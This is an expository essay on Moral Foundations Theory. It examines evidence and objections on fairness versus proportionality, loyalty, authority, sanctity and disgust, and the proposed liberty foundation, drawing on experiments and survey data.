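Say one weaver makes 30 baskets that sell for $1 each, and another makes 10 that happen to sell for $9 each. Together they earn $120. The first weaver should get $60 on the egalitarian view, $90 on the meritocratic view and $30 on the libertarian view. ("Libertarian" is a label for a way of dividing money here, and people who hold this view need not be libertarians in politics.)

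### Haidt's move to proportionality

Haidt's early descriptions of fairness combined reciprocity with equality and rights. In *The Righteous Mind* he narrowed the foundation to proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve. Conservatives had objected that they cared about fairness too, and took it to mean that people who work should be rewarded and people who don't should not live off the rest. Haidt told Edmonds and Warburton, in *Big Ideas in Social Science*, that he came to see how people who value personal responsibility, and resent "leeches and mooches", could find the welfare state deeply offensive. He moved much of the desire for equality to the new liberty foundation, treating it as a form of resentment against domination.

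The theory's new definition of fairness undercut the claim that liberals care more about fairness than conservatives do. That claim rested on questions that emphasized equality and rights. Haidt now held that everyone cares about proportionality, and conservatives somewhat more than liberals, though neither group's values had changed.

The evolutionary story does not obviously support the narrower meaning. Friends who take turns buying lunch reciprocate to keep things even, without calculating who deserves what. Fiske assigned turn-taking and proportional exchange to separate relational models for this reason.

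People who agree that merit should be rewarded can still disagree over a single bonus. Suppose two employees have done equally good work, a third has done badly, and their manager has one bonus that can't be split. If one of the good workers gets it, the other is paid less for the same work. If nobody gets it, good work earns no more than bad. *What Is Fair?* (2024) reports a large American experiment on this kind of conflict between paying equal performers equally and paying better performers more. Participants were divided, and many gave up substantial sums to enforce the principle they preferred. Republicans were more likely to favour paying better performers more.

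### Inequality or unfairness?

Children will sometimes throw something away to keep shares equal. Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson told six- to eight-year-olds about two boys, Dan and Mark, who had cleaned their room and would get erasers as a reward. There were five erasers, and most of the children wanted the experimenter to throw the fifth away. But when the children heard that Dan had done more work, they were happy to give him three and Mark two. In *People Don’t Actually Want Equality. They Want Fairness*, the psychologist Paul Bloom concludes that the children wanted fairness all along.

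Later experiments mostly support Bloom's reading. *The Dilemma of Dividing Five Candies Between Two Children* (2024) describes a similar study in which over 90 percent of American and Israeli children and about 70 percent of Chinese children threw the extra eraser away. About half of the children would even throw away money or a smartphone. Yet people don't regard an unequal division as unfair if a coin toss decided it. Seven- and eight-year-olds will also accept a smaller share for themselves. In experiments reported by Medical Xpress (2016), they preferred throwing away a spare eraser to keeping it, but they tended to give it to the other child when they could. If they simply disliked unequal shares, they would have thrown it away in both cases.

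Antfolk and colleagues tested whether reciprocal altruism explains children's fairness in a study of 120 Finnish children. When a spare eraser would have put them ahead of another child, 58 percent of four-year-olds took it, compared with 4 percent of eight-year-olds. In a second experiment, 106 of the children divided five erasers between themselves, a sibling, a friend and a stranger. If children are fair in order to gain future favours, they should have given more to the sibling and the friend, but on average they gave siblings 1.06 erasers and friends and strangers 1.03 each. The test was not very sensitive, because a child who gave the spare eraser to a friend would end up with fewer than the friend, which children dislike from an early age. Some of the children also said they would take more if nobody were watching, so part of what develops may be a wish to look fair.

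Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Bloom extended the argument to whole societies in 2017, in *Why people prefer unequal societies*. In most laboratory studies that seem to show a love of equality, no participant has done more than the others to deserve the money, so an equal split is also the fair one. People asked to describe an ideal society choose an unequal one. Michael Norton and Dan Ariely found that Americans thought the richest fifth owned 59 percent of the country's wealth, when the true figure was 84 percent. Their ideal distribution was much more equal than both the real one and their estimate, but it still gave the top fifth about three times as much as the bottom fifth.

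In *The poverty of psychology*, the philosopher Chris Bertram (2017) objects that no political philosopher thinks equal amounts of money matter fundamentally. Many egalitarians would pay people more for unpleasant work and accept inequalities that result from free choices. He argues that what the psychologists call fairness is only "equality-with-its-brain-switched-on". This is a good objection to using the surveys against egalitarian philosophy, whose claims are normative. It is weaker against the psychological claim, since many people outside philosophy do use "inequality" to mean differences in income or wealth.

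Goudarzi and colleagues also argue that Starmans and colleagues treat reward for merit as the basis of nearly all judgments about fairness, when many people go by other principles. They cite a 2007 experiment by Alexander Cappelen and others, in which players chose how much to invest, earned a return set by luck, and then divided the proceeds. The researchers estimated that 43.5 percent of players were strict egalitarians, who favoured equal shares whatever anyone had invested. Another 38.1 percent took account of investments but not of luck, and 18.4 percent thought people should keep whatever they had earned. The share of strict egalitarians seems to be at least some evidence against Bloom's claim that there isn't "a smidgen of evidence" that people value equality for its own sake.

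Studies of adults with no money at stake also find a mixture. In an experiment by Almås and colleagues, two workers did a task, one received $6 and the other nothing, and an American or Norwegian spectator could redistribute the money. Spectators in both countries left more inequality in place when the $6 had gone to the more productive worker than when a lottery had decided. On a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (one worker keeps everything), the difference was about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. The two countries had similar proportions of meritocrats, but the United States had many more people who accepted inequality from luck, and Norway many more who equalized even when one worker had done better.

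The same team then ran the experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries and published the results in September 2026 as *Fairness Across the World*. Countries differed mainly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Norwegian spectators left the least inequality and Chinese spectators the most, and that people in China and India were the most likely to see luck and merit as equally good grounds for inequality. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, warns that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, because people in some cultures believe that everything that happens has a meaning.

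An account of fairness based on cheating does not easily explain these results. The worker who wins the lottery has not cheated anyone, but most Norwegians want to take some of the money away. Proportionality explains their reaction, since the loser worked too, but an evolved response to cheats does not. The theory would need to explain how a concern for proportionality grew out of that response, and why this happened to a much greater extent in Norway than in China.

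### Are care and fairness one thing?

Care and fairness are hardest to tell apart when someone is in need. Someone who gives Chloe $450 for her medicine might feel compassion or think that a fair division takes illness into account. Cheating also usually hurts someone, and Gray and others who trace all moral judgment to harm would say people condemn it for that reason.

Care and fairness can conflict. Throwing away an eraser to keep things fair helps nobody. In 1995 Daniel Batson and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which helping someone would be unfair. Participants heard a recording of a terminally ill girl called Sheri, who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable, and could move her up the list ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of those who had listened objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had tried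 to imagine how she felt.

Conflict alone doesn't prove that there are two foundations, however. The appeals for one child and for eight also conflict, though both are about relieving suffering. Better evidence would be something that changed one response but not the other. Batson's group found a hint of this in a companion experiment, where compassion led people to favour someone even though they still agreed that doing so was less fair. Likewise, telling children that Dan worked harder changes how they divide the erasers, though nobody in the story is suffering.

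This supports treating care and fairness as separate processes in older children and adults, whether or not each is innate. But the same test could also split fairness, because information about who worked harder matters a great deal to a meritocrat and not at all to a strict egalitarian. The MFQ-2, the 2023 revision of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, makes this split by scoring equality and proportionality separately.

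## Loyalty, authority and sanctity

Care and fairness can operate between two people who belong to no larger group. Loyalty, authority and sanctity, the other three original foundations, usually involve a community. A traitor betrays a group, a rebel defies a recognized superior, and a whole people normally observes a taboo. Graham and colleagues describe these three foundations as follows.

| | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
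|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral problem | Forming coalitions that hold together | Forming useful relationships up and down a hierarchy | Avoiding infectious disease |
| Original triggers | Threats or challenges to the group | Signs of high and low rank | Waste products, diseased people |
| Current triggers | Sports teams, nations | Bosses, respected professionals | Immigration, "deviant sexuality" |
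| Emotions | Pride in the group, rage at traitors | Respect, fear | Disgust |
| Virtues | Patriotism, self-sacrifice | Obedience, deference | Temperance, chastity, piety, cleanliness |

Listing immigration as a current trigger does not mean that immigrants are unclean, or that disgust at them is justified.

Two of these binding foundations clearly help hold a group together, since loyalty makes people willing to suffer for the group and authority lets it coordinate. Sanctity's role is less obvious, because it evolved to help people avoid disease, which they need to do even when they live alone. Haidt argues in *The Righteous Mind* that people who hold the same flag, book or hill sacred become a moral community. If so, sanctity binds people through what cultures have built on it rather than through its original function.

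People who care a lot about loyalty, authority or sanctity also tend to care about the other two. *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* links all three to a wish to reduce uncertainty and threat, and links care and fairness to empathy. Loyalty, authority and sanctity might go together because they appeal to the same sort of person, regardless of what they do for groups.

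### Competition between groups

Chimpanzee troops compete for territory, and coalitions within a troop compete for rank. Graham and colleagues argue that such contests mattered much more for survival once humans had language, weapons and tribal markings. People who easily formed cohesive coalitions were more likely to be on the winning side.

But everyone on the winning side shares the gains, including men who avoided the fighting. Those men should leave more children than the men who fought, so loyalty should die out over time. The theory's fifth criterion requires a foundation to have helped individuals compared with other members of the same group, and being on the winning side doesn't meet it.

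One solution is group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups that have more of it outgrow groups that have less. Suppose a tribe with 80 loyal members and 20 shirkers defeats a tribe with 20 loyal members and 80 shirkers in a war. In the winning tribe, loyal members average 1.5 surviving children each and shirkers average 2. In the losing tribe, loyal members average 0.5 and shirkers average 1.

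| | Loyal members before | Loyal members after |
|---|---|---|
| Winning tribe | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| Losing tribe | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 130 of 250 (52%) |

Loyalty has become rarer within each tribe but more common overall. The overall increase can continue only if the tribes stay different enough, and shirkers who marry into the winning tribe would soon reverse it.

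Haidt thinks that group selection helped shape human nature. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2012 that it did not, and that advantages to individuals are enough to explain why people fight for their groups. A brave fighter gains a reputation and allies, and a group can punish deserters so harshly that hiding is worse for them than fighting. If Pinker is right, the loyalty foundation could still hold, but its defenders would have to explain it through such rewards and punishments.

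Graham and colleagues also cite a 1954 study in which Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, divided them into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups soon raided each other's cabins and burned each other's flags. The hostility lessened when they later faced problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a broken water supply. Graham and colleagues say the researchers activated the original triggers of loyalty and then deactivated them. Although children may take sides easily, they don't do it automatically. Sherif had abandoned a similar study the year before, when boys who had already made friends would not turn on each other.

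### Loyalty, prejudice and repayment

Loyalty, a commitment to one's own group, is distinct from prejudice, which is hostility to people because they belong to another group, and a person can have either without the other. For example, a woman may support her town's football team through twenty losing seasons and still get on well with rival fans, while a man who despises foreigners may also cheat his own country on his taxes.

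Valuing loyalty often goes together with hostility toward outsiders. Smith and colleagues (2014) found that people who strongly endorsed the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) were more willing to support torturing members of an outside group and to withhold help from them. This link was weaker among people who saw being moral as central to who they were, so valuing loyalty does not inevitably lead to hostility.

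Prejudice is not limited to conservatives either. Psychologists long reported that conservatives were more prejudiced than liberals, but Crawford and colleagues (2015) point out that the older studies mostly asked about groups associated with the left. Several newer studies that also asked about groups on the right have challenged this "prejudice gap".

Loyalty also differs from reciprocity, which depends on getting something back. In 2000 the footballer Luís Figo left Barcelona for its great rival, Real Madrid, which paid the fee specified in his contract. So nobody had cheated Barcelona, but its fans still called him a traitor, and when he came back to play there, someone threw a pig's head onto the pitch.

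Loyalty is harder to apply when someone belongs to several groups. In 2004 an American soldier, Joseph Darby, gave investigators photographs of other soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Some people in his home town considered him a traitor, while others gave him awards for his courage. The loyalty foundation can explain the anger at Darby, but it can't predict whether people will see him as betraying his unit or serving his country, or determine whether he acted rightly.

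### Rank, domination and fear

Authority depends on people accepting someone's rank as rightful, so that disobedience seems wrong and not merely dangerous. A police officer and an armed robber can both make someone stop walking. Someone who runs from the officer may feel guilty, and bystanders may disapprove, whereas someone who slips away from the robber feels only relief and nobody blames them. Graham and colleagues blur this distinction somewhat by listing fear beside respect as a characteristic emotion of authority.

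Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s suggest that people obey an authority more because it seems legitimate than because it is forceful. An experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and in the best-known version 26 of 40 continued to the maximum. The research-training network FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes a 2014 analysis of Milgram's many variations, which found that obedience depended most on how legitimate the scientific project appeared. In later work, people were less likely to comply the more the experimenter's prompts sounded like orders. If people had obeyed out of submission to a dominant person, blunter orders should have worked better. The experiments also show that respecting a legitimate authority can lead people to do terrible things.

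### The left's authorities

Graham and colleagues say that American social conservatives treat obedience and deference as virtues, while social liberals may see them as neutral or even as vices. The psychologist Jeremy Frimer began to doubt this on a bicycle tour of Cuba. He told Live Science (*Liberals Don't Hate Authority After All*) that he wanted to ask two Brazilian socialists at dinner why Che Guevara's image was still everywhere, but the friend who was translating refused because the question would cause offence.

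Frimer, Gaucher and Schaefer (2014), in *Political Conservatives’ Affinity for Obedience to Authority Is Loyal, Not Blind*, argue that earlier research had confused obedience in general with obedience to conservatives. Their first two studies found that the words "obedience" and "authority" make people think of conservative authorities. In the third study, which named the authority, conservatives had a more positive moral view than liberals of obeying conservative authorities, such as commanding officers, while liberals had the more positive view of obeying liberal ones, such as environmentalists. The two groups agreed about neutral authorities, such as office managers.

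In *Who's More Obedient, Left or Right?*, Stewart-Williams concludes that everyone defers to people they see as legitimate authorities, and that left and right disagree about who those people are. But environmentalists don't have rank as commanding officers do, so a liberal who thinks people should do what environmentalists ask may be agreeing with them rather than deferring to them. A better test would be to ask people whether they should follow an order they consider mistaken, because of who gave it. The result for office managers avoids this problem because managers have rank and no obvious politics. It is the strongest evidence that obedience itself doesn't divide the two sides.

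Liberals can be loyal to their country too. *Deep Alignment with Country Shrinks the Moral Gap Between Conservatives and Liberals* (Talaifar and Swann, 2019) reports that liberals and conservatives differed less on the binding foundations among "fused" people, who feel deeply at one with their country. How much someone values loyalty may therefore depend partly on which group the questions bring to mind.

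### Social justice as a group morality

Ronnie Janoff-Bulman and Nate Carnes think the theory leaves out a binding morality of the left. Their own model has six motives, which come from crossing two ways of being moral, restraining bad impulses and doing good, with three objects of concern: oneself, other individuals and the group. For the group, restraint becomes Social Order, which demands conformity to protect the group from threats. Doing good becomes Social Justice, a shared responsibility for the group's welfare with an emphasis on equality. In their view loyalty, authority and sanctity all serve Social Order, so researchers who measure group morality by those three alone will conclude that liberals have none.

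Janoff-Bulman and Carnes (2016), in *Social Justice and Social Order*, tested this with two online samples. Among 311 people, conservatism went with Social Order (0.55 on the same scale as a correlation) and against Social Justice (−0.65). It had no significant relation to the other four motives. In the second sample, of 295 people, they compared political groups. These are the average scores out of 7:

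| | Social Order | Social Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 3.01 | 5.56 |
| Libertarians | 2.84 | 4.80 |
| Republicans | 4.48 | 4.45 |

Janoff-Bulman and Carnes put it too strongly when they conclude that libertarians, not liberals, lack a binding morality. The 42 libertarians scored above the midpoint of 4 on Social Justice, and slightly but not significantly higher than the Republicans. Republicans also endorsed Social Justice about as much as Social Order.

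Graham has replied that care and fairness already cover social justice. Janoff-Bulman and Carnes answer that fairness is about what a particular person deserves, while social justice is about how resources are spread across a whole group. When they combined Social Justice with their Helping/Fairness motive, the statistical model fitted the answers much worse. So the two are distinct, but that doesn't make Social Justice binding. One of its items is that better-off people should help provide for the most vulnerable members of society. Someone could agree out of compassion for poor individuals without feeling any attachment to the society. Agreeing also doesn't require sacrificing anything for the group's survival or condemning those who leave it. Researchers still disagree about how to classify social justice, and *Why has low fertility become a polarized issue?* (2026) uses the term as a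 name for the individualizing foundations.

Janoff-Bulman and Carnes also suggest that societies benefit from having both group moralities. Across 32 countries, those in the middle of a scale from strict to permissive social norms were richer and happier than those at either end. This is a crude test, as they admit, because a country in the middle might have two opposed camps or mostly moderates.

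### From disease to desecration

Our ancestors faced a greater risk of infection when they left the trees, lived in larger and denser groups, and began eating more meat, some of it scavenged. Disgust helps people avoid rotten food, excrement and corpses even if they don't understand what makes them dangerous. Psychologists call such defences against infection the behavioural immune system.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, describe two main theories of how disgust began. One is that it grew out of the rejection of bitter tastes, which often indicate plant poisons. Babies make a gaping face at bitter substances from birth, and rats have a similar response. The other theory is that disgust evolved specifically to avoid infection. A variant of this theory adds that disgust later came to steer people away from unsuitable sexual partners and to coordinate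 the punishment of people who break moral rules.

A concern with chastity can develop fairly easily from either starting point. Just thinking of something disgusting can produce disgust, so people may condemn acts that bring disgusting things to mind even if those acts spread no disease. Landy and Goodwin give the example of necrophilia, which might involve no more than an attraction to corpses. Sex involves bodily fluids and close contact, and many cultures have many rules about it. People who treat their bodies as temples then earn praise for temperance and chastity.

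Disease avoidance is harder to connect to piety, because cutting up a flag for cleaning rags doesn't make anyone sick. Haidt argues that people who can see some things as too filthy to touch can also see others as too holy to touch. In both cases, brief contact can be enough to spoil something. Paul Rozin and his colleagues found that people did not want to drink juice after a dead, sterilized cockroach had touched it, though they knew it was safe. A believer may likewise feel that one obscene act has defiled a shrine, however well someone cleans it afterwards. But this resemblance doesn't show that feelings about sacred things grew out of disgust.

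### Incest by accident

In Sophocles' play, Oedipus marries his mother without knowing it, and still regards himself as polluted when he finds out. If sanctity works like contamination, people should pay less attention to intentions when they judge violations of it than when they judge harm. Young and Saxe (2011) tested this in five experiments in *When ignorance is no excuse*. They mention assault as an example of harm, but their harm stories were about poisoning someone or setting off an allergy.

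In the first experiment, 241 people each read one story and rated how wrong the act was, from 1 to 7.

| | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harming someone | 2.05 | 6.68 |
| Incest with a parent or sibling | 4.24 | 6.03 |
| Consuming dog meat or urine | 5.28 | 6.29 |

Participants largely excused accidental harm but not accidental incest. In another experiment, they did not find accidental incest more upsetting than accidental poisoning, or think that the person who committed it had more control or knowledge. They also were not simply reporting disgust, because they rated intentional incest as more wrong than accidental incest but not significantly more disgusting.

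Failed attempts showed the reverse pattern. Trying and failing to harm someone scored 6.00, while sleeping with a stranger whom one wrongly believed to be a sibling scored only 4.20. Attempted incest scored higher when it came closer to happening, rising to 5.65 when the other person really was a sibling but a fire alarm interrupted the couple just before they had sex.

FORRT's *When ignorance is no excuse* lists one attempt to repeat these experiments, from 2021, which succeeded for four of them. The finding looks reliable, but the difference is one of degree, since people still judged deliberate incest considerably worse than accidental incest. The experiments also used only six stories, and the sanctity stories may differ from the harm stories in other ways, such as how strange they are. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, suggest that people give intentions more or less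 weight depending on the possible gains and losses in the situation. If they are right, a single moral system could treat poisoning and incest differently, and explaining the results would not require a separate foundation.

### Bad smells and harsh judgments

Disgust could be related to moral judgment in three ways. Wrongdoing might cause disgust, disgust might make people judge wrongdoing more harshly, or disgust might make an innocent act seem wrong. The second possibility attracted the most attention, because researchers could test it by disgusting people with something unrelated to the act they were judging.

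In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". Participants judged wrongdoing more harshly when the story contained that word. In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and others reported that people also judged more harshly after smelling "fart spray". A filthy desk, a disgusting memory and a revolting toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting* had similar effects, but only on people who paid a lot of attention to their own bodies.

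Researchers later failed to reproduce some of these results. One team repeated an experiment by Schnall in which washing one's hands after watching the film had softened people's judgments. Their study had a 99 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but they found no effect. Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments and estimated an average effect of *d* = 0.11. At that size, a random disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a random control participant only about 53 percent of the time. Published studies averaged 0.17 and unpublished ones 0.03. After a statistical correction for missing negative results, the estimate was −0.01. In 2020 Ghelfi and colleagues repeated another experiment, in which a bitter drink had made judgments harsher, with more than 1,100 people in 11 laboratories and found no such effect.

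These failures weaken what Landy and Goodwin call arguably the best evidence that emotion drives moral judgment, and so count against the theory's intuitionism. They are weaker evidence against the sanctity foundation, because someone can be disgusted by incest itself even if a bad smell doesn't affect their moral judgment.

People who are easily disgusted tend to be stricter moral judges. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022) combined data from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The link may have little to do with disgust in particular, because Landy and Piazza found in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust* that people who are sensitive to many kinds of feeling make more extreme judgments of many kinds.

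### Disgust and politics

*The embodied roots of disgust*, published in August 2026, reports a survey of 321 Democrats and 311 Republicans in the United States. People who were more easily disgusted were more likely to be Republicans, but only if they were not very aware of bodily sensations such as their heartbeat or breathing. The researchers suggest that people who are less aware of their bodies rely more on what their culture has taught them to find disgusting.

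*Disgust predicts conservative views most strongly in people with low bodily awareness* (Dolan, 2026) is based on a single survey, so it can't show that disgust makes people Republicans. Its measure of disgust sensitivity included reactions to lying as well as to germs and taboo sex, so it covered more than the avoidance of disease. The result also appears to conflict with Schnall's experiments, in which disgust mostly affected people who paid close attention to their bodies. But the studies measured different things, so both could be right.

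The five studies in *Is Disgust a “Conservative” Emotion?* showed that the link between disgust and conservatism also depends on which disgusting things researchers ask about. In *Investigating the conservatism-disgust paradox in reactions to the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ruisch, Boggs and colleagues examined a further difficulty. American conservatives generally worried less about the virus than liberals did, but they should have worried more if conservatives are more easily disgusted and disgust evolved to prevent infection.

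### Is sanctity one thing?

Dolichan Kollareth and James Russell found that witnessing the violation of something sacred provokes anger and other emotions, but not the core disgust that people feel at something rotten. They had earlier reported that the English word "disgust" has no exact translation in Hindi or Malayalam. English speakers also use the word loosely, and someone who says "I'm disgusted by this tax bill" usually means "I'm angry".

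Research on bodily sensations supports the same conclusion for politics. For *Politics embodied* (2026), researchers asked people to map where in their bodies they felt various emotions. According to PsyPost's *You don't just think about politics*, people feel everyday disgust mainly in the stomach and throat, but they felt political disgust in the head and upper body, much like anger. Most political disgust does not concern sacred things, so this is only indirect evidence about sanctity. Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, considers it unresolved whether "moral disgust" is real disgust or just a figure of speech.

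Some evidence suggests that people feel real disgust at moral violations. Landy and Goodwin note that people report disgust at these violations, choose cleaning products after reading about them, and make disgusted faces when they receive unfair offers. They find that disgust is linked somewhat more strongly to sanctity violations than to others. But the faces may be a deliberate signal of disapproval, and unfair offers violate fairness rather than sanctity.

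Kurt Gray and colleagues made a broader objection in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2023). They found that psychologists use "purity" in about nine ways, from obeying God to avoiding revolting food. They argue that these meanings have little in common except that none involves obvious harm to another person, and that such a mixture cannot be a distinct source of moral judgment. Because the term is vague, questionnaire items about purity may also mean different things to religious and non-religious people.

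Defenders of the theory can reply that it predicts this variety, just as care covers both feeding a baby and campaigning for fish welfare. They can also point to Young and Saxe's finding that intentions affect people's judgments of sanctity violations and harm differently.

This answers part of the objection. Care's varied triggers all involve a creature that seems to be suffering or in need, and sanctity's triggers need a common feature too. The best candidate is the idea that contact with certain things contaminates a person, regardless of intent. That idea fits incest, corpses and forbidden food quite well, but it doesn't explain why many religious people would call a man impious for skipping his prayers.

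## Liberty and other proposed foundations

Haidt and his colleagues never claimed that their five original foundations covered all of morality. In 2007 they offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove that another foundation existed, or that the theory should merge or drop any of the five. Under the rules described in Econlib's *Haidt's Bet* (2010), a challenger had to make a written case for a new set of concerns and then collect data showing that it was distinct from the existing five. The theorists judged the challenges and expected to repeat a challenger's research before changing the theory. They also published nine leading suggestions, including liberty, waste, property, honesty, wisdom and self-control.

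The offer expired in August 2009. Nobody won the full prize, but Graham and colleagues report that three nominations earned $500 each. The psychologist John Jost won the first award for suggesting that the theory had missed concerns about liberty and oppression. Elizabeth Shulman and Andrew Mastronarde nominated waste, and the anthropologist Polly Wiessner nominated ownership.

Haidt soon agreed with Jost. In a comment reprinted in Econlib's *Haidt Responds* (2010), he said he had designed the theory to compare cultures. When he applied it to politics, he saw that it was missing something about liberty and did "poorly by libertarians".

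### Bullies and spears

Haidt made the full argument in *The Righteous Mind*, in a chapter that the blog post *138. Righteous Mind* (2016) quotes at length. Reciprocal altruism explains why people get angry at someone who doesn't return a favour. Haidt doubted that it also explains the anger that makes people band together against a tyrant.

Haidt found another explanation in Christopher Boehm's work on hunter-gatherers. Dominant male chimpanzees mostly behave like bullies, and their subordinates sometimes gang up on them and even kill them. Once early humans had spears, physical strength no longer decided every fight. Language then let people agree on who had gone too far. Boehm calls the result a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which ordinary members of the group band together to restrain anyone who tries to dominate them.

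Haidt proposed that the liberty foundation evolved to deal with people who try to dominate others. Its original triggers are signs of attempted domination. Its current triggers include almost any restraint that people see as illegitimate, and on the far left they can include great wealth. The typical emotion is reactance, the resentment people feel when someone forbids them to do something, which often makes them want to do it more.

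This account better explains why bullying became dangerous than why people resent bullies. If groups expelled or killed bullies, evolution would have favoured people who bullied less. People benefit from resisting their own bullies, but someone who attacks another person's bully takes a personal risk for a benefit the whole group shares. Loyalty raises the same difficulty. The theorists also use Boehm's work to defend the authority foundation, so almost any society, equal or unequal, fits the theory.

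Liberty differs from fairness because people can dominate others without cheating them. A landlord who charges a reasonable rent and does repairs promptly still dominates his tenants if he lets himself into their flats and decides who may visit them. A plumber who disappears with a deposit cheats his customer but doesn't control her life.

Liberty is more than a dislike of authority. A recruit may gladly obey her officers and still resent a sergeant who makes recruits wash his car. Haidt gives the example of students at Liberty University, a conservative Christian institution, who favour traditional authority in the family but oppose control by a secular government. Other people don't care about rank and feel no anger at those who have it.

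### What libertarians value

Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, studied libertarians, whom the original theory had described badly. They used surveys from YourMorals.org, a website where visitors choose questionnaires and see their own scores. Between June 2007 and January 2011, 157,804 Americans took part, including 11,994 who called themselves libertarians. About 80 percent of the libertarians were men. Because participants chose to visit the site, researchers can't use their answers to estimate what share of American libertarians holds a given view, but they can compare libertarians with the other participants.

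The researchers wrote 11 questions about liberty in the style of the MFQ, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and 3,732 people answered them. Nine of the questions formed two clear groups. Six were about economic liberty, such as whether successful business people have a right to enjoy their wealth as they like. Three were about lifestyle liberty, such as whether people should be free to do as they choose if they leave others equally free. These are the average scores on a scale from 0 to 5, along with those for the five original foundations:

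| | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic liberty | 4.27 | 2.32 | 3.88 |
| Lifestyle liberty | 4.47 | 3.89 | 3.51 |
| Care | 2.73 | 3.68 | 3.03 |
| Fairness | 3.09 | 3.76 | 3.02 |
| Loyalty | 2.25 | 2.14 | 3.12 |
| Authority | 2.16 | 2.12 | 3.32 |
| Sanctity | 1.35 | 1.37 | 3.00 |

Libertarians scored highest on both kinds of liberty. On economic liberty, their lead over liberals (*d* = 2.56) was large enough that a randomly chosen libertarian would outscore a randomly chosen liberal about 96 percent of the time. On lifestyle liberty, libertarians led liberals by 0.81 and conservatives by 1.19.

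The scores for the original foundations come from 97,036 people, including 8,539 libertarians. Libertarians were clearly lowest only on care. They scored about the same as conservatives on fairness and about the same as liberals on loyalty, authority and sanctity, an unusual combination of the low scores of both groups. Iyer and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they conclude that libertarians endorse every moral principle except liberty more weakly than the other groups do.

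Other surveys on the site were consistent with these results. Libertarians reported less sympathy for unfortunate people than either liberals or conservatives did, and felt less attached to their communities. They were somewhat more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. They also reported more reactance, or resistance to interference (*d* = 0.43 compared with liberals and 0.65 compared with conservatives). People who hate interference may be drawn to libertarianism, but Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that the reactance answers may simply reflect political beliefs that people already hold.

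The economic questions have a similar problem. People who think the successful may do as they like with their wealth are more likely to call themselves libertarians partly because that is what the word means. The two kinds of liberty also correlated at only 0.27, so they share about 7 percent of their variation, which is low for two halves of one foundation. When the researchers analyzed many measures together in a smaller group of 374 people, economic liberty was tied to low concern for others about as strongly as to the other measures of liberty.

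### A vaccine mandate and a company town

Suppose a state fines adults who refuse a vaccine against a dangerous virus. Many conservatives and libertarians would see the state as a bully. Supporters of the fine would mostly appeal to care, but they can appeal to liberty too. A man with a weak immune system might say that people who refuse the vaccine are keeping him a prisoner in his home.

The answers can change when an employer imposes the rule. In October 2021 the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, barred private employers from requiring Covid-19 vaccination for workers who objected. Abbott could say he was protecting workers from domination by their bosses, but a libertarian could reply that he was dominating the employers.

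Suppose a mining company offers the only jobs within a hundred miles. It pays well and on time, but fires anyone who joins a union or criticizes management. People on the left are likely to see the company as the oppressor, because its workers cannot afford to leave. People on the right may be more worried about a government that would break up the company or force it to negotiate.

Haidt expects this kind of disagreement. He thinks liberals use the liberty foundation on behalf of powerless people everywhere, while conservatives use it to defend their own businesses and nation against taxes, regulations and the United Nations. In *Can't We All Disagree More Constructively?*, a later chapter of the same book, he compares two political stories. In the story common on the academic left, people free themselves from oppressive traditions and hierarchies. In Ronald Reagan's story, liberals build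 a federal bureaucracy that restricts the free market.

The left and the right also tend to mean different things by liberty. Iyer and colleagues use the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which is freedom from interference, and positive liberty, which requires the means to pursue one's goals. A libertarian who cares only about negative liberty may see no violation in the mining town, because nobody forced the miners to take the job. Someone who cares about positive liberty will ask whether the miners had any other options.

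The liberty foundation can therefore explain why people on both sides are angry, but it doesn't predict whom they will blame. The mining town also shows a gap between Haidt's definition and Iyer's questions. A miner who hates the company would probably deny that its owner may use his wealth as he sees fit, so the resentment that Haidt describes would lower the miner's score on economic liberty. Neither the definition nor the score can settle whether the mandate or the company is really oppressive, because that depends on when power over other people is legitimate.

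### Which six foundations?

Popular accounts usually treat liberty as an established foundation. Waging Nonviolence's *Understanding gut reactions key to building powerful movements* (2016) lists it among six foundations for activists, and Haidt has written of a "six-foundation morality". But he also called liberty provisional, because his team had not tested it as rigorously as the others. On their website, Graham and colleagues list it as the most prominent of several candidate foundations. *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* counts "five (or six)" foundations.

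Neither the MFQ nor its revision, the MFQ-2, has a liberty scale. The MFQ-2 measures six foundations only because Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness in two in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* uses the same six scales. Some papers nevertheless say that the questionnaire measures liberty. Iyer and colleagues may have contributed to the confusion by labelling their separately written liberty questions "MFQ" in their tables.

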